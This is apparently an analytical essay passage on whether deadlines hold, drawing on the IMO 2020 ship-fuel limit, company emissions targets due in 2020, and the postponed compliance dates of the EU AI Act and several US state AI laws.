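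Refiners knew that these owners would need low-sulphur fuel and that the market for the old fuel would shrink. Some built new units, including one that ExxonMobil opened at Antwerp in 2018, partly with the new limit in mind, to turn heavy residues into diesel and marine gasoil (Pai, 2018, *ExxonMobil Rolls-out New Antwerp Unit to Produce Marine Fuel*). But according to Digital Refining, refiners began planning only in late 2016, and few made major investments because there was too little time to finish them by 2020. Most relied on new blends, which Halff and colleagues had predicted would ease the diesel shortage that other analysts feared.

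The date held without the heavy early investment that Kleit's model requires, because the last-minute option was affordable. A shipowner could comply by cleaning the tanks and ordering low-sulphur fuel. In January 2020 that fuel cost $299 a tonne more than the old fuel in Singapore, according to S&P Global, which was painful but not enough to stop world trade. The difference had fallen to $60 by September.

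### How well ships complied

*IMO 2020*, by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, had forecast 85% compliance in 2020 and full compliance only in 2025. The first-year results looked better than that. IMO received 55 reports of ships unable to find compliant fuel, in a year when more than 60,000 ships were trading, and estimated that sulphur oxide emissions from shipping had fallen by 70%. The pandemic helped by reducing demand for fuel, and Ship Technology noted that supply remained a problem in some smaller ports. Owners who cheated would not have filed reports, though, so the low count is weak evidence that evasion was rare.

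Fuel sales are a better check. In 2021 about 25% of the residual fuel oil in the IMO's monitoring programme, or 30 million tonnes, contained more than 0.5% sulphur, according to ICS's *Sulphur content in Very Low Sulphur Fuel Oil VLSFO* (2022), a paper by shipowners' groups. Ships with scrubbers are allowed to burn such fuel. The CE Delft consortium had expected 3,800 of these ships to use about 36 million tonnes a year, or 9,500 tonnes each. Governments had reported about 3,100 scrubbers to the IMO by the end of 2020. At the same rate, ships with those scrubbers would burn about 29 million tonnes a year, so they could account for nearly all the high-sulphur fuel sold without widespread cheating.

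Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on paperwork. Particles from ship exhaust brighten low clouds, leaving visible lines. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Global Reduction in Ship-tracks from Sulfur Regulations for Shipping Fuel*, trained a computer model to find these lines in images from 2003 to 2020. The lines were at their lowest level on record in 2020, and down by at least half in five major shipping lanes. They stayed just as low in the first seven months of 2021, after most of the pandemic's effect on shipping had passed, so the fuel limit was probably the main cause. *Lightning declines over shipping lanes following regulation of fuel sulfur emissions* (2024) reports that the extra lightning that ship exhaust had encouraged over two busy lanes near Singapore has fallen by more than 40% since 2020.

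This evidence doesn't give an exact compliance rate for the open ocean. The closest direct measurements come from northern European waters, where a stricter limit of 0.1% applies. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency (2020) used helicopters to measure the exhaust of 602 ships and found 12, or 2%, clearly over that limit, down from 3.6% the year before. Ships on the high seas are less likely to be caught and may comply less often.

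Yuan and colleagues also found a benefit of making the limit global. When a 0.1% limit took effect off the North American coast in 2015, ships rerouted to spend less time inside the zone. After 2020 a ship could still avoid the strictest coastal limits, but it could not lawfully burn the old fuel on any route without a scrubber.

### Deadlines that can move in both directions

Both agreements allowed their dates to change. Carmakers discounted California's deadlines because the state reviewed them every two years, but firms had less reason to discount the Montreal Protocol's, because its reviews mostly brought dates forward. A producer that delayed its work on substitutes in the hope of relief risked facing an earlier deadline and a competitor with a product to sell. In 1990 the members stated in writing that the 1992 review was meant to speed up the schedule.

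The ship-fuel clause could only move the date later, but it allowed a single review, of one question, with one alternative date. After the IMO answered that question in 2016, shipowners who wanted more time had no scheduled opportunity to ask for it, whereas methyl bromide users had one every year.

The rules of review were only part of the reason the Montreal Protocol's deadlines moved earlier. Members voted for earlier dates because the science had become more alarming and substitutes were arriving sooner than expected. If the 1990 panels had reported that refrigerators could not work without CFCs, the same voting rules would probably not have led to earlier dates.

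### Were these problems simply easy?

Sceptics can argue that these deadlines held because they were relatively easy to meet. Ships in coastal zones had been burning fuel with 0.1% sulphur since 2015, so no invention was needed, and the uncertainty was how much fuel refiners could make. CFC producers were few, rich and already working on replacements. By contrast, the American railways had to develop parts of their braking system, and California's carmakers needed a battery that did not yet exist.

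The Montreal Protocol supplies the best evidence for this view. It covered both CFCs and methyl bromide, with the same members, trade limits and expert reviews. The deadline held almost completely for CFCs, which had good substitutes, but slipped by years for methyl bromide, whose users often lacked them. The treaty's design cannot explain that difference, although the number of users and the looser exemptions may explain part of it.

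Halons fit the argument less well. They had the earliest deadline, yet for some uses, such as putting out fires in aircraft engines, nothing else worked as well. Rich countries could still stop production in 1994, partly because the treaty banned new halons but let owners recycle old ones, so the deadline could be met before every user had a replacement.

How close a substitute is also depends on what firms expect from regulators. DuPont stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1980, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when they seemed likely again. In 1985 the industry had no replacement ready for sale. The ship-fuel limit did not look easy to everyone beforehand either. EnSys thought it might be infeasible, and Wood Mackenzie expected full compliance to take until 2025. The objection that these deadlines were easy is circular if "easy" means only that they held. It is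 stronger if "easy" means something an outsider could have checked when the date was set, such as whether anyone was already selling a substitute. The ship-fuel limit was easy in that sense in 2008, because refiners already sold marine gasoil. The main replacements for CFCs in refrigerators were still in the laboratory in 1987, when governments agreed to only a 50% cut. Governments did not promise an end date until 1990.

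## Company emissions targets that ended in 2020

A company that sets its own emissions target can change the date whenever it likes or stop mentioning it, whereas carmakers, railways and shipowners could not lawfully move the deadlines that governments set for them. Of 1,041 companies with a target due in 2020, 633 reported meeting it, 88 reported falling short, and 320 never reported a result.

### How the study classed each target

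These counts come from *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a working paper by business-school researchers Jiang, Kim and Lu (2023). *Nature Climate Change* published a later version in January 2025, and Lu (2025) reports the same totals for that version. The researchers chose 2020 because companies tend to set targets for round years, and it was the first year in which enough targets ended for a study.

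The data come from CDP, a non-profit organisation that surveys companies every year about their emissions and climate targets. The researchers kept the targets outsiders were most likely to know about. A target had to run for more than three years and cover over 80% of the relevant emissions. It also had to apply to a company's direct emissions, such as those from burning fuel (Scope 1), or to emissions from producing the electricity and heat it buys (Scope 2). The researchers excluded targets for emissions by suppliers and customers (Scope 3), which companies control less and measure less reliably. On average, the targets required a total cut of 24%, or about 3% a year.

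The researchers classed a target as achieved if the company's latest report on it put progress at 100% or marked it as achieved, even if that happened before 2020. They classed it as failed if the company still reported it as incomplete in the 2021 survey, which covered 2020, and as disappeared if the company's last report on it came before that survey and showed it as incomplete.

The researchers counted a company as a failure if any of its targets failed. But they counted a company that met one target and stopped reporting on another as a success, and they excluded companies that stopped answering CDP altogether. These last two choices probably make disappearance look rarer than it was.

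### The success rate

The success rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the 320 companies that did not report a result.

| Assumption | Companies that succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 320 | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| All 320 failed | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
| All 320 succeeded | 953 of 1,041 | 92% |
| 63% of the 320 failed | About 751 of 1,041 | 72% |

The last row uses an estimate in Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The researchers found that 63% of the 117 disappeared companies they examined, all of which had promised to cut their total emissions, would have missed their targets. Only 12% of the companies that reported a result missed theirs. Applying the 63% to all 320 disappeared companies is a rough guess, because many of the others had promised only to cut emissions per unit of output.

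Among the 320 companies, over 60% of those with share-price data had cut emissions faster than the median for their industry, although a company can do this and still miss its own target. Some replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one. Hyundai Motor told CDP in 2018 that it had moved its target year to 2030 and 2050 to match the government's goals and the Paris climate agreement.

But a company that stops reporting on a target has abandoned it, whatever happened to its emissions. Counting companies that either missed their target or stopped reporting on it, 408 of the 1,041 (39%) slipped, and more than three-quarters of those 408 never reported a result.

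### Finnair's replacement targets

In 2017 Finnair, Finland's national airline, announced that it would cut its emissions intensity by 17% from the 2013 level by 2020. By the end of 2019 it had made 54% of that cut, whereas steady progress would have achieved 86%. Finnair called the target "unreachable during the coming year" in its sustainability report for 2019, and did not report an outcome for 2020.

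| Announced | Target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Cut emissions intensity by 17% from 2013 | 2020 | Not reported |
| March 2020 | Halve net emissions from 2019 | 2025 | Replaced in October 2024 |
| March 2020 | Become carbon neutral | 2045 | Replaced by net zero in 2050 |
| October 2024 | Cut emissions intensity by 34.5% from 2023 | 2033 | Pending |

FlightGlobal reported that Finnair made two promises in March 2020, which the airline's management called the most ambitious sustainability strategy in aviation. According to Biobased Diesel's *Finnair redefines its climate commitments, pushes back net-zero target date*, Finnair replaced its 2025 target with a 2033 target that would cut total emissions by only about 13%.

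Finnair attributes the change to its finances after the pandemic, the closure of Russian airspace and the declining role of carbon offsets, which are payments for emission cuts made elsewhere. Its carbon-neutrality goal relied largely on offsets, and the 2033 target is stricter in that it does not allow them. None of these reasons explains the first miss, because Finnair was already well behind before the pandemic. It has moved its nearest deadline from 2020 to 2025 and then to 2033, and dropped both earlier targets before anyone could check the final results.

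### What it cost to miss a target

The failures received little publicity. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, but only 26 of the reports acknowledged the shortfall, 16 of them plainly. Companies issued 12 press releases about targets they had met and none about targets they had missed. Journalists covered three of the 88 failures and wrote 14 articles about the 633 successes, so they ignored nearly all outcomes of both kinds.

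The study found no clear sign that investors penalized companies for missing their targets. CDP gave investors the 2020 results on 11 October 2021. Over the five trading days around that date, shares in the companies that had missed their targets fell by 0.18% relative to the market, too little to distinguish from zero. Trading volume did not rise, which suggests that investors were not acting on the news. US companies that missed their targets did not face more shareholder proposals on the environment either.

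The researchers compared how media sentiment and environmental ratings changed at companies that missed their targets and at companies that met them. They also measured how these scores changed when a company first reported its 2020 target to CDP.

| Measure | Change after failing | Change after setting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term media sentiment (out of 100) | +0.4, not significant | +0.7, or 1.3% |
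| Asset4 environmental score (out of 100) | +1.7, not significant | +1.4, or 2.1% |
| MSCI environmental score (out of 10) | −0.1, not significant | +0.2, or 3.9% |

Companies thus gained a little from setting a target and lost nothing measurable from missing it. Within the margin of error, missing a target could have lowered the Asset4 score by at most about 0.4 points, much less than the gain from setting one, but it could have lowered the MSCI score by up to 0.3, slightly more than the gain. The tests also cover only 2021, so they would miss any later penalty.

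MSCI scores did fall by 5% for one group, the companies that failed at comparatively easy targets. MSCI told the researchers that it takes past achievement into account. The drop was one significant result among many tests, so it could be due to chance.

Publicity may matter more. After headlines about their missed targets, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx fell 5.8% and 4.2% relative to the market over about twelve trading days, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Shares in Gildan Activewear, whose headline did not mention the failure, fell 0.3%. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and many other things can move a share price in that time.

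Investors may also have had little reason to punish a missed target. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days across 2,417 announcements. The fall was larger at companies with externally checked emissions data, and companies whose shares fell more later cut their emissions intensity more. Shareholders therefore seem to see a credible target as a cost. Among companies whose shares fell, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals later made significant cuts. A company can use executive pay to penalize a missed target even if nobody outside the company does.

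Companies rarely face outside penalties for missing a voluntary emissions target because usually no regulator enforces it, as with an AI company's voluntary safety promise. Stefan Reichelstein, a Stanford accounting professor, told Columbia News Service that a substantial carbon price would make targets more credible because companies would have to pay for the emissions they failed to cut.

### Which companies failed or stopped reporting

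Failure was most common among materials companies, at 14%, while none of the 51 property companies failed. Disappearance was most common in energy, at 39%, and in South Korea, where 26 of 46 companies stopped reporting on their targets. Companies in high-emission industries made up 77% of the failures but 61% of the successes. The working paper does not report whether harder targets failed more often.

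In any given earlier year, the companies that failed and those that disappeared were about 9 percentage points more likely than successful ones to be behind a steady path to the target. The average chance for all companies was 10%. Annual progress reports therefore gave some warning.

Laws that require environmental disclosure did not go with better results.

| Companies based in countries with | Number | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
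|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory environmental disclosure | 750 | 57% | 9% | 34% |
| No such requirement | 291 | 71% | 7% | 22% |

Jiang and colleagues suggest that where outsiders watch more closely, dropping a target may hurt a company less than admitting failure. Alternatively, companies that are watched less closely may find it easier to exaggerate their success. The laws also did not necessarily require companies to report on their targets, and the comparison does not adjust for industry or country, so it is weak evidence that disclosure rules backfire.

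### How far to trust the results

Companies reported their own progress, and outsiders cannot easily check it. The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. Accounting rules also let a company calculate its Scope 2 emissions either from the electricity grids it uses or from the renewable power contracts and certificates it buys. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that between 2021 and 2025, median Scope 2 emissions for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, fell by 39% under the first method and 59% under the second. NVIDIA and T-Mobile reported zero under the second method despite substantial emissions under the first.

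Many targets were also modest. A company can meet a target of cutting emissions by 3% a year partly because its electricity supplier closes a coal plant or because it sells a factory. *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* (Aldy, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate voluntary cuts from those that carbon prices, regulations and subsidies would have produced anyway. It also finds that CDP's surveys omit many corporate targets. The 1,041 companies were probably better than average, since they invested more in cutting emissions and had higher environmental scores than other companies that answered CDP's surveys.

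The pandemic could have pushed the 2020 results either way. Lower output made it easier to cut total emissions, but FedEx missed its target as cargo surged. The researchers still found no clear penalties when they left out the hardest-hit industries, though that check provides little evidence about the success rate. The pandemic matters less for the disappearances, because only 15% of the 320 companies stopped reporting in 2020.

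### Revisions to targets for 2025 and 2030

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for targets that ended in 2025, but several large companies have changed their targets before the due date.

| Company | Earlier target | Revised target |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Net-zero operations, travel and supply chain by 2030 | 40% cut by 2030, net zero by 2050 |
| Neste | Emissions halved by 2030, zero by 2035 | Halved by 2035, 80% cut by 2040 |
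| PepsiCo | Net zero by 2040 | Net zero by 2050 |
| Shell | Net carbon intensity down 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 | Down 15–20% by 2030, no 2035 target |
| UBS | Target due in 2025 | Due in 2035 |

HSBC set its 2030 date in October 2020, so reaching net zero in 2050 would give a delay ratio of about 3.0. Neste, a Finnish fuel producer, told investors that the spending needed was "currently not realistic", according to S&P Global. Trellis' *It’s time we all come to grips with today’s emissions-reduction reality* reports the PepsiCo change and cites Alison Taylor, a business professor at New York University, who says companies were usually advised to aim too high as a signal of ambition, even without a clear plan. The planning fallacy cannot fully explain targets that companies never expected to be easy to meet.

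Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, describes how companies disclosed changes to their emissions targets. Shell put its revision in small print on page 49 of a report. UBS put its revision on page 44 and described the old target as "replaced".

These examples are hand-picked, and a broader survey is more encouraging. The consultancy PwC found that 82% of 3,547 companies had kept or strengthened their climate commitments over the previous year, according to ESG Today's *82% of Companies Maintaining or Accelerating Climate Goals*. But the other 18% is a large share for a single year when many targets run for a decade. The share of companies raising their commitments also fell, from 36% to 23%. A survey based on disclosures may also miss companies that stop publishing them. Nearly 300 US companies that published a sustainability report in 2024 did not publish one in 2025, according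 to Trellis' *Hundreds of companies skipped publishing sustainability reports in 2025*.

Emissions data suggest that companies will revise more of their targets. Tonello reports that 58% of S&P 500 companies with Scope 1 targets had flat or rising direct emissions between 2021 and 2025. Some may still meet their targets through late investment or cuts made before 2021, but only 24% of the sustainability executives polled were confident about most of their goals. When asked what might lead them to change or delay a target, 55% named cost or competing uses of capital, and 37% named the available technology.

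Net Zero Tracker found that among the 30 largest food and agriculture companies, short-term targets were being dropped or delayed while longer-term pledges became more common. Much the same happened at Finnair. By 2030, investors may make it harder for companies to drop or delay targets. Climate Action 100+'s *What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* (2026) reports that some investors now track and respond to weakened targets, which few seem to have done when the 2020 targets came due.

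## Compliance dates in AI law: the EU AI Act and US state laws

Only legislators can change a date in an AI law, whereas a company can quietly drop its own climate target. Legislators have changed such dates in Colorado, California and the EU. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, by 16 months for some and a year for others, six days before the first were due to apply. Other AI rules took effect on their original dates, including the EU's duties for makers of large AI models and California's requirement that AI companies publish how they manage severe risks.

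### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and makes firms disclose certain other uses, such as chatbots. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The EU signed the Act on 13 June 2024 and gave each part its own starting date.

| What applies | Date set in 2024 | Date now | Delay ratio |
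|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses; training of staff in AI | 2 February 2025 | Same | 1.0 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Same | 1.0 |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Same | 1.0 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Same for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | 1.2 for older ones |
| A supervised test scheme for new AI in every country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 1.5 |
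| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 1.6 |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 1.3 |

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original timetable, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current one. The ratios are calculated from the day of signature. Those for future dates will hold only if those dates do not change again.

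Stand-alone high-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit, marks exams or helps the police. The product group covers AI that performs a safety function in goods the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Before selling either kind, a provider must manage its risks, check the data behind it, document how it works, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. The provider, or sometimes an outside body, then assesses whether the system meets these requirements. Breaking these rules can cost a firm up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

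### The missing standards

The Act states most of these requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no number or test. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a firm that follows them is presumed to comply. A firm can comply without them, but it then has to work out for itself what the Act requires and defend its interpretation to a regulator.

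The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) records that they missed both that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By April 2025, Euronews (2025) was reporting that the work would run into 2026. In slides presented to the Council of the EU, where the national governments meet, the standards committee expected the first standards in the second half of 2026. At the time, the duties these standards were meant to explain were due to begin in August 2026.

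The first standard, on providers' quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one of the first parts of a larger set covering risk management, cybersecurity and logging. It took 38 months from the request instead of 23, a delay ratio of 1.7. Firms got no legal protection from following it until 14 October, when it took effect as a harmonised standard, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still unfinished that month.

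In its slides, the committee attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. These explanations may be true, but an outsider could have predicted the delay from the past record alone. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), and the Commission had asked for unusually hard standards in under two years. Like the expert on Kahneman's curriculum team, the Commission had access to the record of similar projects. At the average pace, a request made in 2023 would produce standards in 2029.

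In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish the six most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the key standards ready by the end of 2026. If a draft did well in public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Because comments would wait for the next edition, some standards may also appear sooner but with known problems.

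Like the standards, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were late. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* lists their due date as 2 February 2026. Many governments were also late in naming the national authorities that would enforce the Act. In the EU's official account, the AI delay, unlike the American railways' delay, came only from outside dependencies, and most of the late suppliers were public bodies.

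### From a movable date to a fixed one

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until the standards were ready, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission would first confirm that standards or other adequate help existed. The rules would then apply six months later to stand-alone systems and twelve months later to systems in products. If the confirmation came late or never, the rules would still apply to stand-alone systems on 2 December 2027 and to systems in products on 2 August 2028.

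If the Commission had confirmed on 31 December 2026 that the standards were ready, stand-alone systems would have had to comply by the end of June 2027, about five months before the final date. A confirmation after early June 2027 would not have brought their deadline forward. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national officials, defends the scheme as a lesson from the original timetable, which had not matched the time needed for implementation.

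The scheme had two weaknesses. Firms would not have known their deadline until six or twelve months before it arrived. Also, many of the people who write the standards work for companies that the rules cover, and the scheme would have given them some control over when the rules began. A company that wanted more time would have had a reason to prolong the drafting.

The Parliament and the governments kept the final dates and dropped the link to the standards. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they had hoped to agree in late April 2026 but disagreed about regulated products. They settled in May, and the Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the governments on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. If the talks had failed, the original duties would have applied from 2 August with no harmonised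 standard in legal effect.

This delay came closer to the deadline than the one Congress gave the railways with two months left, although firms had known since November that a delay was likely. In July 2025, after more than 40 European companies called for a two-year pause, a Commission spokesman had ruled one out. The Commission held that position for four months, as long as California kept to its September 2000 vote to retain its electric-car quota.

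Fixed dates let firms plan, but if the standards are late again, the rules will apply without them or the EU will have to pass another amendment. The regulation calls for the Commission to have everything ready "in due time" and sets dates for some of the guidance, such as 1 August 2027 for advice to makers of regulated products. It has no penalty for missing these dates and no interim milestones for firms, unlike the 2015 extension of the railways' deadline, which had milestones.

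### What the amendment weakened

As well as moving dates, the amendment weakened a duty that had been in force for 18 months. Since February 2025, the Act had required firms to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Firms now only have to take measures that support such understanding, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any particular level. A delay ratio cannot show this change, because the duty started on time.

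The amendment removes machinery from the main high-risk rules altogether. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the protection may end up the same, but nobody can check until the Commission has written them. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves convenience or efficiency, unless its failure could endanger people or property.

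An exemption in the original Act makes the later dates matter more. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply until its provider significantly changes its design. The amendment clarifies that having one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt the whole model. A firm that sells the first copy of a CV-screening program in November 2027 can go on selling the same program for years without meeting the requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to sell that first copy by July 2026. Software changes often, so many products will lose the exemption, but firms and regulators will probably argue over which changes are significant. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and that date has not moved.

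### What kept its date

The Act's first bans applied from 2 February 2025 as planned, even though the Commission didn't publish its guidelines on them until two days later. The bans cover practices such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and inferring employees' emotions at work. Few companies had to give up an important product to comply.

The duties on general-purpose models are better evidence, because they required real work and depended on a document that was late. Providers must write technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice explaining how to meet these duties. The code came out on 10 July, a delay ratio of 1.2,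 but the duties still began on schedule three weeks later, on 2 August 2025.

Several features made this date easier to keep than the high-risk ones. The duties fell on a small number of companies, many of which had helped draft the code. Providers had until August 2027 to bring models already on sale into compliance. The Commission could not fine providers for the first year because its powers over them started only on 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, states that most of the relevant providers signed the code, but it does not show how well they followed it. Compliance can lag even when a legal date holds.

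The code also shows that firms can learn what a law means without a harmonised standard. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It treats the code as a practical substitute, although following the code does not bring the same legal presumption as following a harmonised standard.

The law that delayed the high-risk rules also added two bans and gave firms less than five months to prepare for them. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans also cover systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, if the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. No harmonised standard defines reasonable steps, and the term is open to dispute.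 Legislators were willing to leave that uncertainty to firms and courts when the harm was plain and few people would defend the product.

### The case for and against the EU's delay

Supporters of the delay can point out that a firm cannot sensibly prepare for a requirement that hasn't been specified. If it guesses wrong, it pays for compliance twice. National authorities might also have interpreted the same vague wording differently. These problems are the regulation's stated reason for moving the dates. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). This is weak evidence that the old date was impossible to meet, since any firm would rather pay for compliance later.

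The missing standards are an incomplete argument for delay, because the Act already let the Commission write "common specifications" with the same legal effect if standards were late. These were not ready either. A full set might have been as hard to write as the standards, but the Commission could have started with the requirements that were easiest to define. It could also have asked for the documentation and logs in 2026 and left the technical tests for later.

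Much of the harm from the delay falls on the people these systems affect. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring program in 2027 can still use discrimination and data-protection law, but has no assurance that anyone tested the program first. Some people will still lack that assurance after the new dates, because older systems are exempt.

The delay also rewarded firms that had done nothing, as relief does in Kleit's model. The EU's case differs because firms had an honest excuse, but it applied to all of them equally, so a company that had spent two years preparing got the same 16 months as one that had not begun. The railways had to meet conditions to get their last two years, whereas the EU attached none, and the regulation's reasons for the delay do not mention how much firms had prepared.

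Other critics think the rules themselves are too burdensome. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. If she is right, the same companies will have the same complaints in 2027, and the second deadline will come under as much pressure as the first.

### Colorado's three dates

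Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. Like the AI Act, it covered decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It required firms that built or used such systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Firms that used them also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he had reservations and urged legislators to improve it before that date, so firms knew from the start that it might change.

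| Decision | Start date | Content | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Original duties | 1.0 |
| August 2025 | 30 June 2026 | Unchanged | 1.2 |
| May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Narrower replacement law | 1.5 |

Colorado legislators met in a special session in August 2025, could not agree on how to rewrite the law, and postponed it instead. They reached agreement the following spring, and the governor signed the repeal and replacement on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026), less than seven weeks before the second deadline. The new law focuses less on the technology and more on its effects on people, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Among other things, it requires meaningful human review of automated decisions.

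The 1.5 in the last row makes Colorado's delay look less serious than it was, because it measures the arrival of a smaller law. The original law never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so it counts as abandoned by the measures used for the older cases. Firms that built compliance programmes for February 2026 will be able to reuse some of that work, but they spent more than firms that ignored the law.

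Business groups have also objected that the new date leaves too little time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The state's attorney general has to write rules that explain the law, and published a second draft on 6 October 2026, less than three months before the law takes effect. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. That would have raised the ratio to about 2.1.

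The draft kept the 1 January start date, and the attorney general offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that such a statement does not bind anyone and gives firms nothing to plan around. He has a point, but a non-binding promise of leniency keeps some pressure on firms that a formal extension would remove. If the leniency lasts, though, the start date will have slipped in practice.

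*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. The suspension probably doesn't settle whether firms are safe from enforcement under the new law. The Chamber was still asking for a grace period in late October 2026, which it probably wouldn't have needed if firms had felt safe.

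### California, New York and Illinois

A law that requires companies to produce documents can take effect quickly. California's SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The on-time start does not show whether each company's document, such as xAI's, was good enough.

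California delayed a different law, the AI Transparency Act of September 2024. It requires large providers of AI image, video and audio tools to mark what their systems produce and to offer a free tool that detects the mark. The hidden mark must be very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible, and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. The law was due to start on 1 January 2026. In October 2025 the state moved the start to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's marking rules were due to begin, which gives a ratio of 1.5. In mid-July 2026 AI Law Tracker still listed that date.

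New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but has a shorter limit for reporting incidents, 72 hours. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after signature. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, including a start date of 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for developers, which suggests that it intends to keep that date.

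Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, with audits starting in 2028. An older Illinois law on AI in employment took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and requires them to tell workers when they use it.

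Illinois's law is a useful comparison with Colorado's because both aim to prevent discrimination by AI and apply far beyond the technology industry. Illinois added AI to an existing civil-rights law without requiring employers to set up a new programme or carry out yearly assessments. Colorado required both, and its compliance date slipped twice.

### Can Washington move the states' dates?

Unlike California's car rules, state AI laws do not need federal permission, so the federal government can stop them only by passing a law that overrides them or by defeating them in court. In 2025 Congress considered a bill that included a ten-year freeze on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he criticised Colorado's law by name in the order.

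An executive order cannot cancel a state law, and no federal statute has moved any of the 2026 or 2027 start dates. Federal pressure may still have had an effect, because a state that expects a lawsuit has a reason to pass a narrower law. Colorado passed one a month after xAI sued. But its legislators had been trying to narrow the law since before the president's order, so federal pressure can explain at most the timing.

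The risk that a federal law will end a state duty is hard to quantify because it doesn't depend on whether companies are ready. Such a law could come a week before the duty starts or years afterwards, even if the state wants to keep its date, as California did with its 2035 car rule.

### Do duties to publish hold better?

These laws suggest the hypothesis that deadlines slip for duties that need outside standards but not for duties to publish documents. The dates that have already arrived or moved give it some support.

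| What the duty demands | Date held | Date slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Publish or report something | California's SB 53 | None |
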